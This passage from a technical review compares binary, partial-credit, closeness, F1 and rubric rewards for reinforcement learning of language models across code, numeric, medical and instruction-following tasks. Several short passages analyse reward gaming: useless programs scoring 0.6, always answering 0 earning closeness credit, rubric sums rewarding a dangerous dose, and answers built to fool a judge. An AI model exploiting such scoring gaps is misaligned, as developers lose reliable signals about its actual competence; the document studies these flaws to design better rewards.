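Sun and colleagues' main experiment used a family of problems based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured marks, and the player builds a factory that reads the tape and accepts or rejects the robot. They invented a small programming language for describing the factories, so a model could not have seen solutions in its training text. In this family, called HAS, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern (such as green, green, red, blue, blue) and reject the rest. The model, a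 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, solved none of the problems even with 128 attempts at each.

They trained it on 742 HAS problems in three ways:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Pass rate throughout | Pass rate rose, then levelled off after about 100 steps; full passes stayed below 0.01% |
| Pass rate for about 100 steps, then binary | Full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100% |

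As theory predicts, binary training failed because there were no successes, which made every group a zero-signal group. Rewarding the pass rate got learning started but did not complete it. One likely reason is that a factory can pass many tests without recognising the pattern. Each tape has only two possible outcomes, so even a factory that rejects everything gets some right.

A hypothetical example suggests why the switch to a binary reward helped. In a group of 16 programs, one passes every test, eight pass 90% of the tests and seven pass half. With pass rates as rewards, GRPO gives the full pass an advantage of 1.31 and each of the eight near-misses 0.82, so the near-misses' combined advantage is five times that of the correct program. With the binary reward, the full pass gets 3.87 and every other program gets −0.26. The binary reward therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly,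 provided that one occurs.

Successes can be very rare. Sun and colleagues sampled 768 programs per step. If one program in 10,000 passed every test, the policy would produce a full pass about every 13 steps. At one in 1,000, it would produce about three every four steps. So the warm-up only had to produce a policy that occasionally succeeded. The long flat stretch fits this account. So does a further experiment, in which they saved successful attempts and added up to three of them to later groups for the same problem. The sudden improvement then came earlier, although the final climb was slower.

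Training on easier problems can also produce the first successes. Sun and colleagues trained the model on easier Manufactoria families and then on one about matching patterns, which prepared it to master HAS almost completely. A similar sequence that ended with a family about comparing numbers did not, although the two intermediate families were about equally difficult. Warming up with the pass rate needs no extra problems. Easier problems can replace that warm-up if they teach the right skill, but a developer may not know in advance which ones do.

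### Credit for programs that merely run

Very small models often fail before the tests become relevant, because their programs do not run or print nothing. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, give credit for these earlier stages. A program with a syntax error scores 0. One that parses scores 0.2, one that runs without crashing 0.4, and one that prints anything at all 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests passed. (A separate term, which penalises insecure code, made no difference in their evaluation because the security checker found no problems in any of the programs.)

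They designed the scale after examining how models fail on a collection of contest problems. Roughly 60% of failed programs printed the wrong output and 25% printed nothing, and a binary reward gives both the same score as a syntax error. But on this scale, a useless program that always prints "hello" scores 0.6, only 0.4 less than a full solution. This resembles the format bonus discussed earlier and can cause the same trouble on hard problems. When *Agnostics* (2025) gave a flat 0.2 to programs that ran but printed wrong answers, the resulting models, trained on Lua, did worse on Lua problems than a model trained on Fortran.

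Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model and evaluated it on 20 problems. After fine-tuning on examples, 45% of its programs had valid syntax and none passed any tests. Of three versions with further reinforcement learning, two did worse on syntax, at 15% and 25%. The third, which continued training from an earlier version, reached 60% and passed at least one test on one of the 20 problems. They describe the study as a pilot and say it still needs a controlled comparison with a binary reward.

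Their follow-up, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), includes binary training and uses 100 problems. Binary training left the model worse than fine-tuning alone did. Staged credit from the start gave valid syntax on only 27% of problems. The best schedule began with the binary reward and then moved to partial credit, the reverse of the order that worked on HAS. This schedule reached 63% valid syntax and passed at least one test on 9% of the problems.

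A binary phase seems unlikely to help a model that almost never earns the reward, so the difference may come from something else, such as longer training or chance. The headline measures are also much weaker than a full pass, since a program that passes one test may still be far from correct. These pilots show at most that staged credit can teach a small model to write programs that run.

### How rare do full passes have to be?

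The results so far suggest that partial credit matters when the policy would otherwise never sample a correct program, and adds little when the policy already samples one occasionally.

Sun and colleagues ran two other experiments on tasks where the model already had some success. The first used a Manufactoria family that the model could solve on rare occasions. Binary training from the start made slow progress with some setbacks, while 100 steps of pass-rate training beforehand made later progress faster and steadier. In the second, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls, and it could already solve some of the easiest problems. With only the binary reward, the full-pass rate stayed close to zero for a long time and then jumped to about 70% around step 200. A sudden breakthrough after a long plateau therefore does not require partial credit, as long as the policy has some successes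 to build on.

The rule is less useful for the hardest problems than it seems. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, pass-rate training raised the pass rate slightly but never produced a full pass. The 774 contest problems that neither of Li and colleagues' policies solved are further evidence of this limit. Partial credit can help when full passes are lacking, but only if the partly correct programs are steps toward fully correct ones.

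HAS was an unusually favourable case. All 742 training problems have the same kind of solution, so what the policy learns from one lucky program can help with every other problem. Contest problems often need different ideas, and a success on one may not help with the next. Sun and colleagues also note that in large mixed collections, training rarely returns to any particular hard problem often enough for a breakthrough. Their result shows that partial credit can help a model learn a new method, but adding pass rates to an ordinary training set probably wouldn't produce the same jump.

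### A result that does not fit easily

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for partial credit on ordinary contest problems. It trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B to solve problems and revise its own earlier attempts, and compared three rewards on the same training data. One is all-or-nothing. The other two depend on how many tests, run in order, the program passes before its first failure. The linear reward is this count as a fraction of all the tests, and the third reward is the square of the linear one. The table shows pass@1 on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

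| Training | Late 2024 problems | Early 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| Binary reward | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Linear reward | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Squared reward | 70.4 | 61.6 |

The linear reward beats the binary one by 4.0 and 4.5 points on the two sets, and the squared reward beats it by 6.2 on both. These gaps are about twice the size of any difference in average scores that Li and colleagues found, and in the opposite direction. Training with the binary reward barely improved the model. When Fu and colleagues let the models revise their answers over up to 16 rounds, the one trained with the binary reward did slightly worse than the untrained one. Even before training, the model solved more than half of the test problems.

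This result is consistent with the simple rule if the training problems were much harder for the model than the test problems. They may have been, since about 4,200 of the 8,700 training prompts asked the model to revise an earlier attempt, and about 3,800 of those attempts were wrong. The groups were also small, with eight rollouts instead of 16. For a problem that the policy solves one time in 20, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, while all 16 fail only 44% of the time. The revision prompts and the smaller groups would both produce more zero-signal groups under the binary reward. But Fu and colleagues do not report how many such groups there were, so this explanation is a guess.

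Fu and colleagues' partial score may also be better than the pass rate. A program that fails the first test and passes the other nine has a pass rate of 0.9 but gets a reward of 0 from Fu and colleagues. Squaring also widens the gaps near the top of the scale. Suppose the four programs from the earlier example, which pass 0, 3, 5 and 9 of ten tests, each get all their passes before their first failure. Under GRPO, the linear reward gives them advantages of −1.30, −0.38, 0.23 and 1.45, while the squared reward gives −0.91, −0.63, −0.12 and 1.66. With squaring, the half-correct program loses probability and only the best program gains. This makes the update more like a binary one but still provides a signal when no program is fully correct. Unlike a constant discount on incomplete programs, squaring still has an effect after GRPO's rescaling, because it changes the relative distances between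 the scores.

The experiments cannot separate these explanations because Fu and colleagues did not try the ordinary pass rate, and Li and colleagues did not try counting up to the first failure. Running both scores on both sets of training data would show whether the problems or the scoring made the difference. So far, the evidence that partial credit adds nothing once a model sometimes succeeds is limited to the ordinary pass rate and to a few models and training sets.

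### Beyond small models and contest problems

The models in these comparisons have 1.3 to 24 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the strongest current systems. Partial credit should be less valuable for stronger models on problems of a given difficulty, because they fail completely on fewer of them. But developers also give stronger models harder problems, so zero-signal groups may not become less common.

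The runs were also short. Sun and colleagues saw no improvement for about 450 steps before their breakthrough, while the comparison in *Magistral* ended after 250, too early to show a benefit that arrives that late. Li and colleagues trained for longer but used the same settings for both rewards instead of tuning them for each. Neither they nor Fu and colleagues report how much results vary between repeated training runs. Fu's scores are averages over 16 rounds of testing, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

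Test conditions can affect scores more than the choice of reward does. On the early 2025 problems, Fu and colleagues measured 48.3% for the original Qwen3-4B without further training. Li and colleagues measured 37.7% for the same model after binary training, on what appears to be the same set of 175 problems. The two teams used different sampling settings, so only comparisons within each paper can show the effect of the reward.

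Nearly all the evidence comes from short, self-contained programs. Li and colleagues say that agentic software development, in which a model works on an existing codebase over many steps, still needs study. Partial credit may behave differently there. Full success is often rare on long tasks, which favours a finer score. But an existing codebase usually has many tests that pass before the model changes anything, so an agent that does nothing would have a high pass rate, and one that attempts a real repair but breaks something could score lower. A developer could reduce this problem by giving credit only for tests that failed at the start and penalising the agent for breaking tests that had passed. The results on contest problems do not show whether such a score would train better agents than a binary one.

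## Training runs that grade an answer by closeness or on a scale

A test suite splits a program's job into separate checks, and partial credit comes from counting the ones that pass. A single number can't be split this way, so partial credit for it usually depends on the size of the error. Whether that makes sense depends on the task. If a model estimates how long a program takes to run, 118 milliseconds is a better answer than 500 when the true time is 117. If the model is solving a mathematics problem whose answer is 117, a closer number may not reflect better understanding. For example, if the correct solution is 9 × 13, a model that finds this method but miscopies 13 as 31 gets 279, while a model that adds two irrelevant numbers, 100 and 18, gets 118 and earns more credit for closeness.

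### Which guess each score favours

Even for estimates, the best guess depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to the answer being 10, 0.3 to 4 and 0.3 to 0.

| Guess | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.80 | 40.80 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3.60 | 19.20 |
| 5.2 | 0 | 3.84 | 17.76 |

Exact match favours the most probable value, absolute error favours the median and squared error favours the mean. The mean, 5.2, is certain to be wrong. That may be acceptable for a running time, but on a problem with one right answer, squared error rewards averaging three possible solutions.

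Restricting partial credit to small errors limits this effect. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) trains models to read values from charts, with a reward that falls smoothly from 1 for a perfect reading to 0 at a relative error of 2% or more. In the example above, such a reward would favour 10 again, because no compromise lies within 2% of any possible answer.

For forecasts of yes-or-no events, favouring the mean is exactly right, since the mean of a 0-or-1 outcome is its probability. The Brier score is the squared error of a stated probability. If an event has probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

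p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest at q = p. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 on average and stating 1 costs 0.30. Absolute error would instead reward the model for stating 1, and so for overconfidence. An all-or-nothing reward for landing on the correct side of 50% would give 0.51 and 0.99 the same score.

### Scoring the whole number

Ordinary supervised training scores each token of a number separately. If the target is 100, then 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit, even though 101 is nearly right and 200 is double the target. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a squared-error reward on the finished number works better. It uses 100 tabular datasets and small networks that write each prediction as eight binary digits.

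Supervised training alone gave an average R², the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions explain, of 0.637. Further training with the best of three penalties on individual digits raised it to 0.639, and a reward based on the number as a whole raised it to 0.651. The 0.651 came from ReMax, which compares each sampled answer with the model's single most probable one. GRPO reached only 0.632, slightly below supervised training alone. When the networks wrote decimal digits, GRPO did much worse than ReMax, and removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation closed most of the gap.

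The reward also made the predictions less varied. Their entropy, which measures how spread out the sampled outputs are, fell by more than half during training. A single sample became more accurate, but the original networks came closer to the truth when Chen and colleagues picked the best of many samples for each input. Reinforcement learning made good predictions more frequent but did not extend the range of what the networks could produce.

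Two teams used squared-error rewards to train models to predict, from source code, how long a GPU program takes to run. Both measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions put the programs in perfect order. Chen and colleagues reached 0.60, compared with 0.56 after further supervised training. Park and colleagues, with a 4-billion-parameter language model, also reached 0.60, but their supervised model had already reached 0.61. The figures are only roughly comparable because the teams used different models and data splits, but the apparent benefit of the reward seems to depend heavily on how good the supervised model was.

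The reward helped a little on other measures. In Park and colleagues' runs, it cut the average error on running times from 0.013 to 0.012 milliseconds and the typical error on one of three molecular properties by about 7%. It made almost no difference on the other two properties.

### Why squared error narrows the guesses

If a model's guesses vary at random around their average, the expected squared error has three parts:

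(average guess − average target)² + variance of the guesses + variance of the target

Training cannot change the last part. It can reduce the first by improving the model's estimate, which may be hard, and the second by making every sample the same number. The score therefore penalises variation even when the model has good reason to be unsure.

Park and colleagues saw this in training. For running times, the standard deviation of the guesses for a program was 0.014 milliseconds after supervised training and 0.001 after training with squared error. They then built intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Averaged over five datasets, and after a correction to the intervals' width, the actual share was off by 15 percentage points with supervised training and by 42 with squared error, which would leave a user of the squared-error model with little idea which predictions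 to trust.

Losing variation can also hurt accuracy. The final prediction in these experiments is the average of 32 samples, so errors on opposite sides of the target partly cancel. If all the samples fall on the same side, their errors can't cancel.

### Scoring the guesses as a set

Park and colleagues' alternative, the Distribution-Aware Reward, first scores all K guesses for an input together. With guesses p₁ to p_K and target y, the score of the set is

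R = −(1/K) Σₖ |pₖ − y| + (1/(2K²)) Σₖ Σₗ |pₖ − pₗ|

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards distance between guesses. The whole expression is the negative of the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for forecasts given as distributions. Each guess's reward is the score of the full set minus the score of the set without that guess.

In the earlier example, the target is 5 and the guesses are 3, 4 and 8. The average distance from the target is 2. The three pairs of guesses are 1, 4 and 5 apart, which makes the second term 1.11, so the set scores −0.89. Without the 8, the average distance is 1.5 and the second term is 0.25, so the score is −1.25. Including the 8 raises the set's score by 0.36.

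| Guess | Squared-error reward | GRPO advantage from squared error | Score of the set without this guess | Set-based reward | GRPO advantage from set-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.11 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.11 | −1.25 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.31 | −1.25 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Squared error makes the 8 less likely. The set-based reward makes the 8 and the 4 more likely by the same amount, and it makes the 3 less likely, which adds little that the 4 does not already provide. The three guesses average exactly 5, but they would average 3.5 without the 8.

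The second term rewards spread only up to a point. If the third guess were 20 instead of 8, it would lower the set's score by 0.97. The score is highest when every guess is on the target, so a model that reliably answers correctly gains nothing by varying its guesses.

With this reward, the rank correlation on running times rose to 0.66, and the error in the 90% intervals fell to 3 percentage points. On a second task, predicting a program's peak memory use, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for squared error. Adding a bonus for variety to the squared-error reward did not have the same effect. The correlation on running times was 0.59 with a variance bonus and 0.52 with an entropy bonus.

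The method needs enough guesses to form a useful set. Park and colleagues used 12 per input, and with only four the correlation on running times was 0.59, no better than with squared error. On the same task, the supervised model still had the better continuous ranked probability score, which is the quantity the reward is meant to improve. Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult programs for which the narrower set of guesses was far off. The models in these experiments wrote only a number, with no reasoning before it, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first.

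### Closeness against exact match

The running-time experiments have no exact-match comparison, and a model would almost never earn an exact-match reward on a target with many decimal places. Whole-number ratings allow a fairer test. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge model to rate other models' answers. When the reference rating is 5, the usual all-or-nothing reward treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong, while squared error penalizes the 1 more.

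The correction did not help. The table shows the average correlation with reference ratings over four benchmarks, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 63.2 |
| Exact-match reward | 64.1 |
| Squared-error reward | 63.4 |
| Reward on the predicted distribution | 67.9 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the supervised model already gave the right rating in many samples. Both rewards give all those samples the same score, no matter how confident the model was.

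Their own method uses the probability the model assigns to each possible rating. If the model gives 5 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.1, its expected rating is 4.9. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 4.8. The model would most likely answer 5 in both cases, but when 5 is correct the squared error of the expected rating is 0.01 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The reward can therefore favour the reasoning that led to the more confident correct rating.

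The full method adds a bonus for the probability of the correct rating, and without that bonus the correlation was 66.0. The method also trains the predicted rating directly, as in supervised learning, so it changes more than the reward. Removing the direct training lowered the correlation only to 67.3, which suggests that most of the gain came from rewarding better reasoning. The finer score helped when it contained information missing from the printed rating.

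Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on the main argument for partial credit. Using groups of eight, they trained on prompts for which some ratings were exactly right and others were wrong, and reached a correlation of 67.2. The correlation fell to 65.3 when they added prompts for which every rating was wrong. Exact match gives no signal on these added prompts, while the graded reward can still rank the wrong ratings, but the extra signal seems to have made training slightly worse here.

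Exact match can also be enough for numerical answers when the model starts out reasonably accurate. Verma trained a model to count objects in images, giving credit only for the exact count, and accuracy rose from about 78% to 100% in roughly 127 steps.

### Overlap with a reference answer

Short text answers pose a different problem, because a correct answer may use different words from the reference. A common graded score is word-overlap F1. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

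F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about past conversations. Their single graphics processor had room for groups of only four answers. With an exact-match reward, no answer earned credit in several hundred steps, so the model could learn only from a small formatting bonus. After they switched to an F1 reward, the average task reward was 0.23 by step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is enough variation for GRPO to rescale.

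The training signal returned, but the model improved very little. The best of three training sets raised F1 from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another. F1 was also the training reward, so some of this gain may come from wording that matches the references more closely. A separate language model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and these ratings did not improve. The model with the best F1 received slightly lower ratings than the untrained one on both benchmarks.

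Two of the benchmark's questions show how F1 can misjudge answers. When the reference answer was "Spotify", a trained model replied with a correct 14-word sentence, which has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/14, for an F1 of 0.13. On another question, the reference is "24 days", and the wrong answer "33 days" would score 0.5 because it shares one of two words. A short wrong answer can therefore score higher than a long correct one. Exact match would give "33 days" a zero, but it also gives the correct sentence about Spotify a zero. A looser pass/fail check, such as whether the answer contains the reference phrase, might also have restored a training signal, but He and colleagues do not report trying one.

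Verma found that the F1 reward for a model trained to answer questions by searching held steady at 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Overlap is a better guide when the answer is a location in an image. Intersection over union divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. For example, if the target is a 10-by-10 square and the prediction is the same square shifted sideways by 2, the boxes share an area of 80 and cover 120, for a score of 0.67. Only a more accurate box raises the score, so it is hard to game. In a run by Verma on locating described objects, the average overlap rose from 0.32 to a peak of 0.88 at step 44, then fell to 0.79 by step 84. There was no matching run with an all-or-nothing reward, so the result shows that a model can learn from overlap but not that overlap is the better reward.

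### Closeness in mathematics

Some of the apparent benefit of softer scoring in mathematics comes from recognising correct answers in unfamiliar forms. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) replaces exact match with a continuous score for how well an answer agrees with the reference. This score beat exact match on both training sets and at every model size tested. But on mathematics, rules that check whether two expressions are equivalent were more reliable, and they corrected some of the softer score's mistakes. Accepting 0.5 for 1/2 makes the correctness check more accurate, but it doesn't show whether a wrong number should get credit for being close.

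Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, do give such credit. They train a small model on mathematics problems with guidance from a larger one, and score a wrong numerical answer by

1 / (1 + |answer − target| / max(|target|, 1))

which they then multiply by a fixed weight. For a target of 117, the formula gives 0.99 to an answer of 118 and 0.42 to the 279 from the copying error. It also gives 0.5 to an answer of 0, and it does so on every problem whose target is at least 1 in size. A model that always answered 0 would therefore earn half the maximum closeness credit without reading the question.

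Jha and Kumar use the score to weight a term that makes the sampled text more likely, without subtracting a group average as GRPO does. The term therefore raises the probability of a wrong but close solution even when other attempts at the same problem were correct. The larger model's guidance may counteract this.

On grade-school mathematics, the complete system scored 4.4 points higher than a simpler version with a binary reward. But the complete system also adds several other components, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of closeness credit. Early in training, about 49% of solutions were correct, and closeness credit modestly raised the share that earned a noticeable reward, to about 55%.

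### Four levels or ten?

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found that a rating scale with more levels was not better when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions to programming problems. The model sees one correct and one incorrect solution and rates its confidence in each. It succeeds if it rates the correct solution higher, and its reward depends on the gap between the two ratings. They compared a four-point scale (−2, −1, 1 and 2) with what they call a ten-point scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The table gives results in percent.

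| | Four-point scale | Ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, programming | 56 | 37 |
| At least one success in 16 attempts, programming | 83 | 85 |
| Average accuracy, mathematics | 53 | 50 |
| At least one success in 16 attempts, mathematics | 82 | 82 |

The coarser scale made the model much more reliable on programming, although the finer one did slightly better when one success in 16 attempts was enough. Garg and colleagues suggest that small amounts of partial credit gave a weaker learning signal. But the model outputs the ratings itself, so changing the scale also changed the task, and choosing between eleven numbers may be harder to learn than choosing between four. A cleaner experiment would keep the rating scale the same and vary only how finely the reward divides it.

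Even a reward with four levels can reinforce failures. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, a model prefers the incorrect solution and scores −1, but the group's average is −1.125. Its advantage before normalisation is +0.125, so training makes the mistake more likely. In one batch from early in training, 18% of all rollouts were failures with a positive advantage, which cannot happen with a binary reward.

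Their remedy is to compare each rollout's reward with zero or the group's average, whichever is higher. The mistaken judgment then gets an advantage of −1. This discourages every failure, and worse failures more strongly. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the remedy lowered average accuracy on programming from 67.1% to 65.5% but raised it on mathematics, which the model had not trained on, from 60.2% to 61.7%.

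## Training runs that score answers against a rubric

Partial credit for medical advice requires a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, because there is no target value to compare the answer with and no tests to run. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 rubric criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. But a training set may need a separate rubric for each of 20,000 prompts, so developers often have a language model write them.

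Gunjal and colleagues used two OpenAI models to write rubrics, GPT-4o for medical questions and o3-mini for science. Given a question and a reference answer, the model wrote one-sentence criteria that a judge could check without further knowledge of the subject. It also gave each criterion an importance label, which set its weight. The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average.

### One rubric and two answers

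One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous.

The two answers compared here are made up. Answer A recommends 150 mEq over four hours and explains that correcting the whole deficit at once could overshoot. Answer B works through the formula with the patient's values, says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis requiring caution, warns about rapid correction, and recommends all 780 mEq. The criteria below are slightly shortened.

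| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780, then adjusts for safety (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Says the base deficit means severe acidosis (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
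| Avoids giving the full dose without mentioning the risks (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 5.3 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 | 2.9/5.3 = 0.55 |

Answer B recommends five times the reference dose and still scores higher. The instructions for writing the rubric say that missing an essential point makes an answer invalid, but a weighted sum can't enforce that rule. The right dose is worth only 19% of the score, so an answer can make up for a wrong dose by meeting easier criteria. A policy may learn to exploit this.

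### Rubrics against plain ratings

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO for 300 steps on each subject, using groups of 16 answers and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubrics with two simpler rewards in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, either with no guidance or after comparing it with a reference answer.

The best rubric reward beat the unguided rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It beat the reference-based rating by only a small margin. A fixed list of four general criteria (correct, complete, concise, helpful) did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

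A second experiment, which used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the benefit comes from. All the rubric rows use a single rating from a judge that has read the rubric.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Unguided rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
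| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that reference into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference did no better than the reference answer alone. So a large part of the benefit seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a reference or a rubric.

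The weights mattered less than one might expect. In a related set of runs, the policy trained with the full rubric scored 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the importance labels and 34.9% with the essential criteria alone. Rubrics helped most when the judge was weak. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, while with a 14-billion-parameter judge the difference was 0.1 points.

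### Many verdicts or one

The weighted sum in the bicarbonate example is called *explicit aggregation*. The alternative, *implicit aggregation*, is the judge's single rating from 1 to 10.

With the seven weights above, the weighted sum can take 34 different values, while the rating used in implicit aggregation can take ten. Yet implicit aggregation gave Gunjal and colleagues their best results overall. The unguided rating also has ten levels, so the rubric's advantage over it comes from better information about the answer rather than a finer scale.

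The two methods also combine the criteria differently, so this doesn't show that a coarser scale is better. A judge that reads the whole list can rate answer B 2 out of 10 because it would give a dangerous dose, whatever else B gets right. A later experiment supports this explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the wording of medical criteria fixed and found that scoring them as one list recovered nearly 40% of the loss in appropriateness that summed scores had caused.

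A single rating also has problems. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction, using one overall score from a fixed rubric as the reward. The reward kept climbing during training, but the model's win rate against its original version levelled off at around 55–65%.

A weighted sum can also give some criteria too much influence even when the weights look fair. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad answers more widely on some criteria than on others. For example, if the judge gives good answers 0.9 and bad answers 0.1 on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first has four times the influence even though both have the same weight.

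### Checklists for following instructions

Many requests contain criteria, such as a length limit or a required topic. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, turned 130,000 real user requests into checklists. They gave a 72-billion-parameter model answers of varying quality from four smaller models, and it listed the ways an answer could fail and weighted each checklist item from 0 to 100.

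The researchers then had the same large model score each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. When a program could check an item exactly, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. In early runs, the models being trained sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added an item to every checklist that required a direct response.

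These runs used direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO. They sampled two answers to each request, computed a weighted checklist score for each, and trained the model to make the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the other. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect the update, but the runs used differences on individual checklist items to select the 40% of pairs with the clearest contrasts.

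The table compares this with two reward models (networks trained to predict people's preferences) and with the same judge without a checklist. The starting model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three benchmarks test specific constraints, and the last two compare answers to general requests with another model's answers.

| Source of preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
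|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist is the only method that doesn't reduce performance on any benchmark, but the paper's title overstates its advantage, since Skywork is slightly better on Arena-Hard and far better on AlpacaEval. The comparison with the judge that has no checklist is the most informative, because both methods use the same model and average 25 scores. As with medical rubrics, the checklist helped even though the scoring scale was no finer.

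On FollowBench, the share of individual constraints satisfied rose from 82.6% to 84.4%, and the share of answers satisfying all their constraints rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. At the hardest level, the share of answers satisfying all their constraints rose from 54.4% to 61.8%, so the policy wasn't just satisfying more of the easy items. However, Viswanathan and colleagues did no run in which only answers meeting the whole checklist were preferred, so a binary version might have done as well.

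The quality of the checklist matters too. When the large model wrote checklists from the request alone, without seeing sample answers, the FollowBench figure reached only 72.8%. Seeing real failures probably helps the model include items that distinguish one answer from another, rather than items that every answer satisfies, which can't change the ranking.

### Rubric credit on top of a correct answer

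When a question has a known answer, a developer can keep the correctness check and add credit for other qualities. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. Several strong models propose criteria for each question, and a further step merges these criteria into one list of essential and additional items.

If a program can check an item, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer and the program compares it with the target, accepting equivalent forms such as 2/3 for 4/6. The extracting model doesn't see the target, so it can't copy it when the answer leaves the value out. A judge model scores the remaining items 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model sees the image, because with it the model might solve the question itself.

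The item scores go into a weighted sum, but failing any essential item sets the whole reward to 0. This gate stops answer B from getting credit despite its dangerous dose. It would also give answer A a zero, because A leaves out the formula, which is also an essential item. A gate makes mistakes in the list of essential items much more harmful.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on three sets of questions, once with this reward and once with a reward that checked only the final answer. Before training, the model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks.

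| Training questions | Final answer only | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The benchmarks grade final answers, so the improvement is more than a better match to a rubric. But the gaps are small, and for each run Yu and colleagues report the saved checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks. They did this for both rewards, but it means each figure partly reflects luck.

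The improvement may come from groups in which all the rollouts are right, since the rubric can still rank them on the additional items. That would fit the training curves, in which answer-only training often levelled off or declined while rubric training held up for longer. The improvement probably doesn't come from groups in which every answer is wrong. If a right-or-wrong answer is an essential item and all the rollouts miss it, the gate gives them all 0, as a binary reward would, so the group provides no signal.

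Yu and colleagues ran ablations only on the judge, using 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. Removing the programs left accuracy on ordinary answers at about 95%. But it raised the rate of undeserved credit from 11.5% to 15.1% for responses that never gave a final answer, and from 18.0% to 21.2% for responses designed to fool the judge. Letting the extracting model see the target had similar effects (15.7% and 22.4%). They didn't train policies without the programs, the gate or the additional items, so it is unclear which of these improved the benchmark scores.

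### More signal without more correct answers

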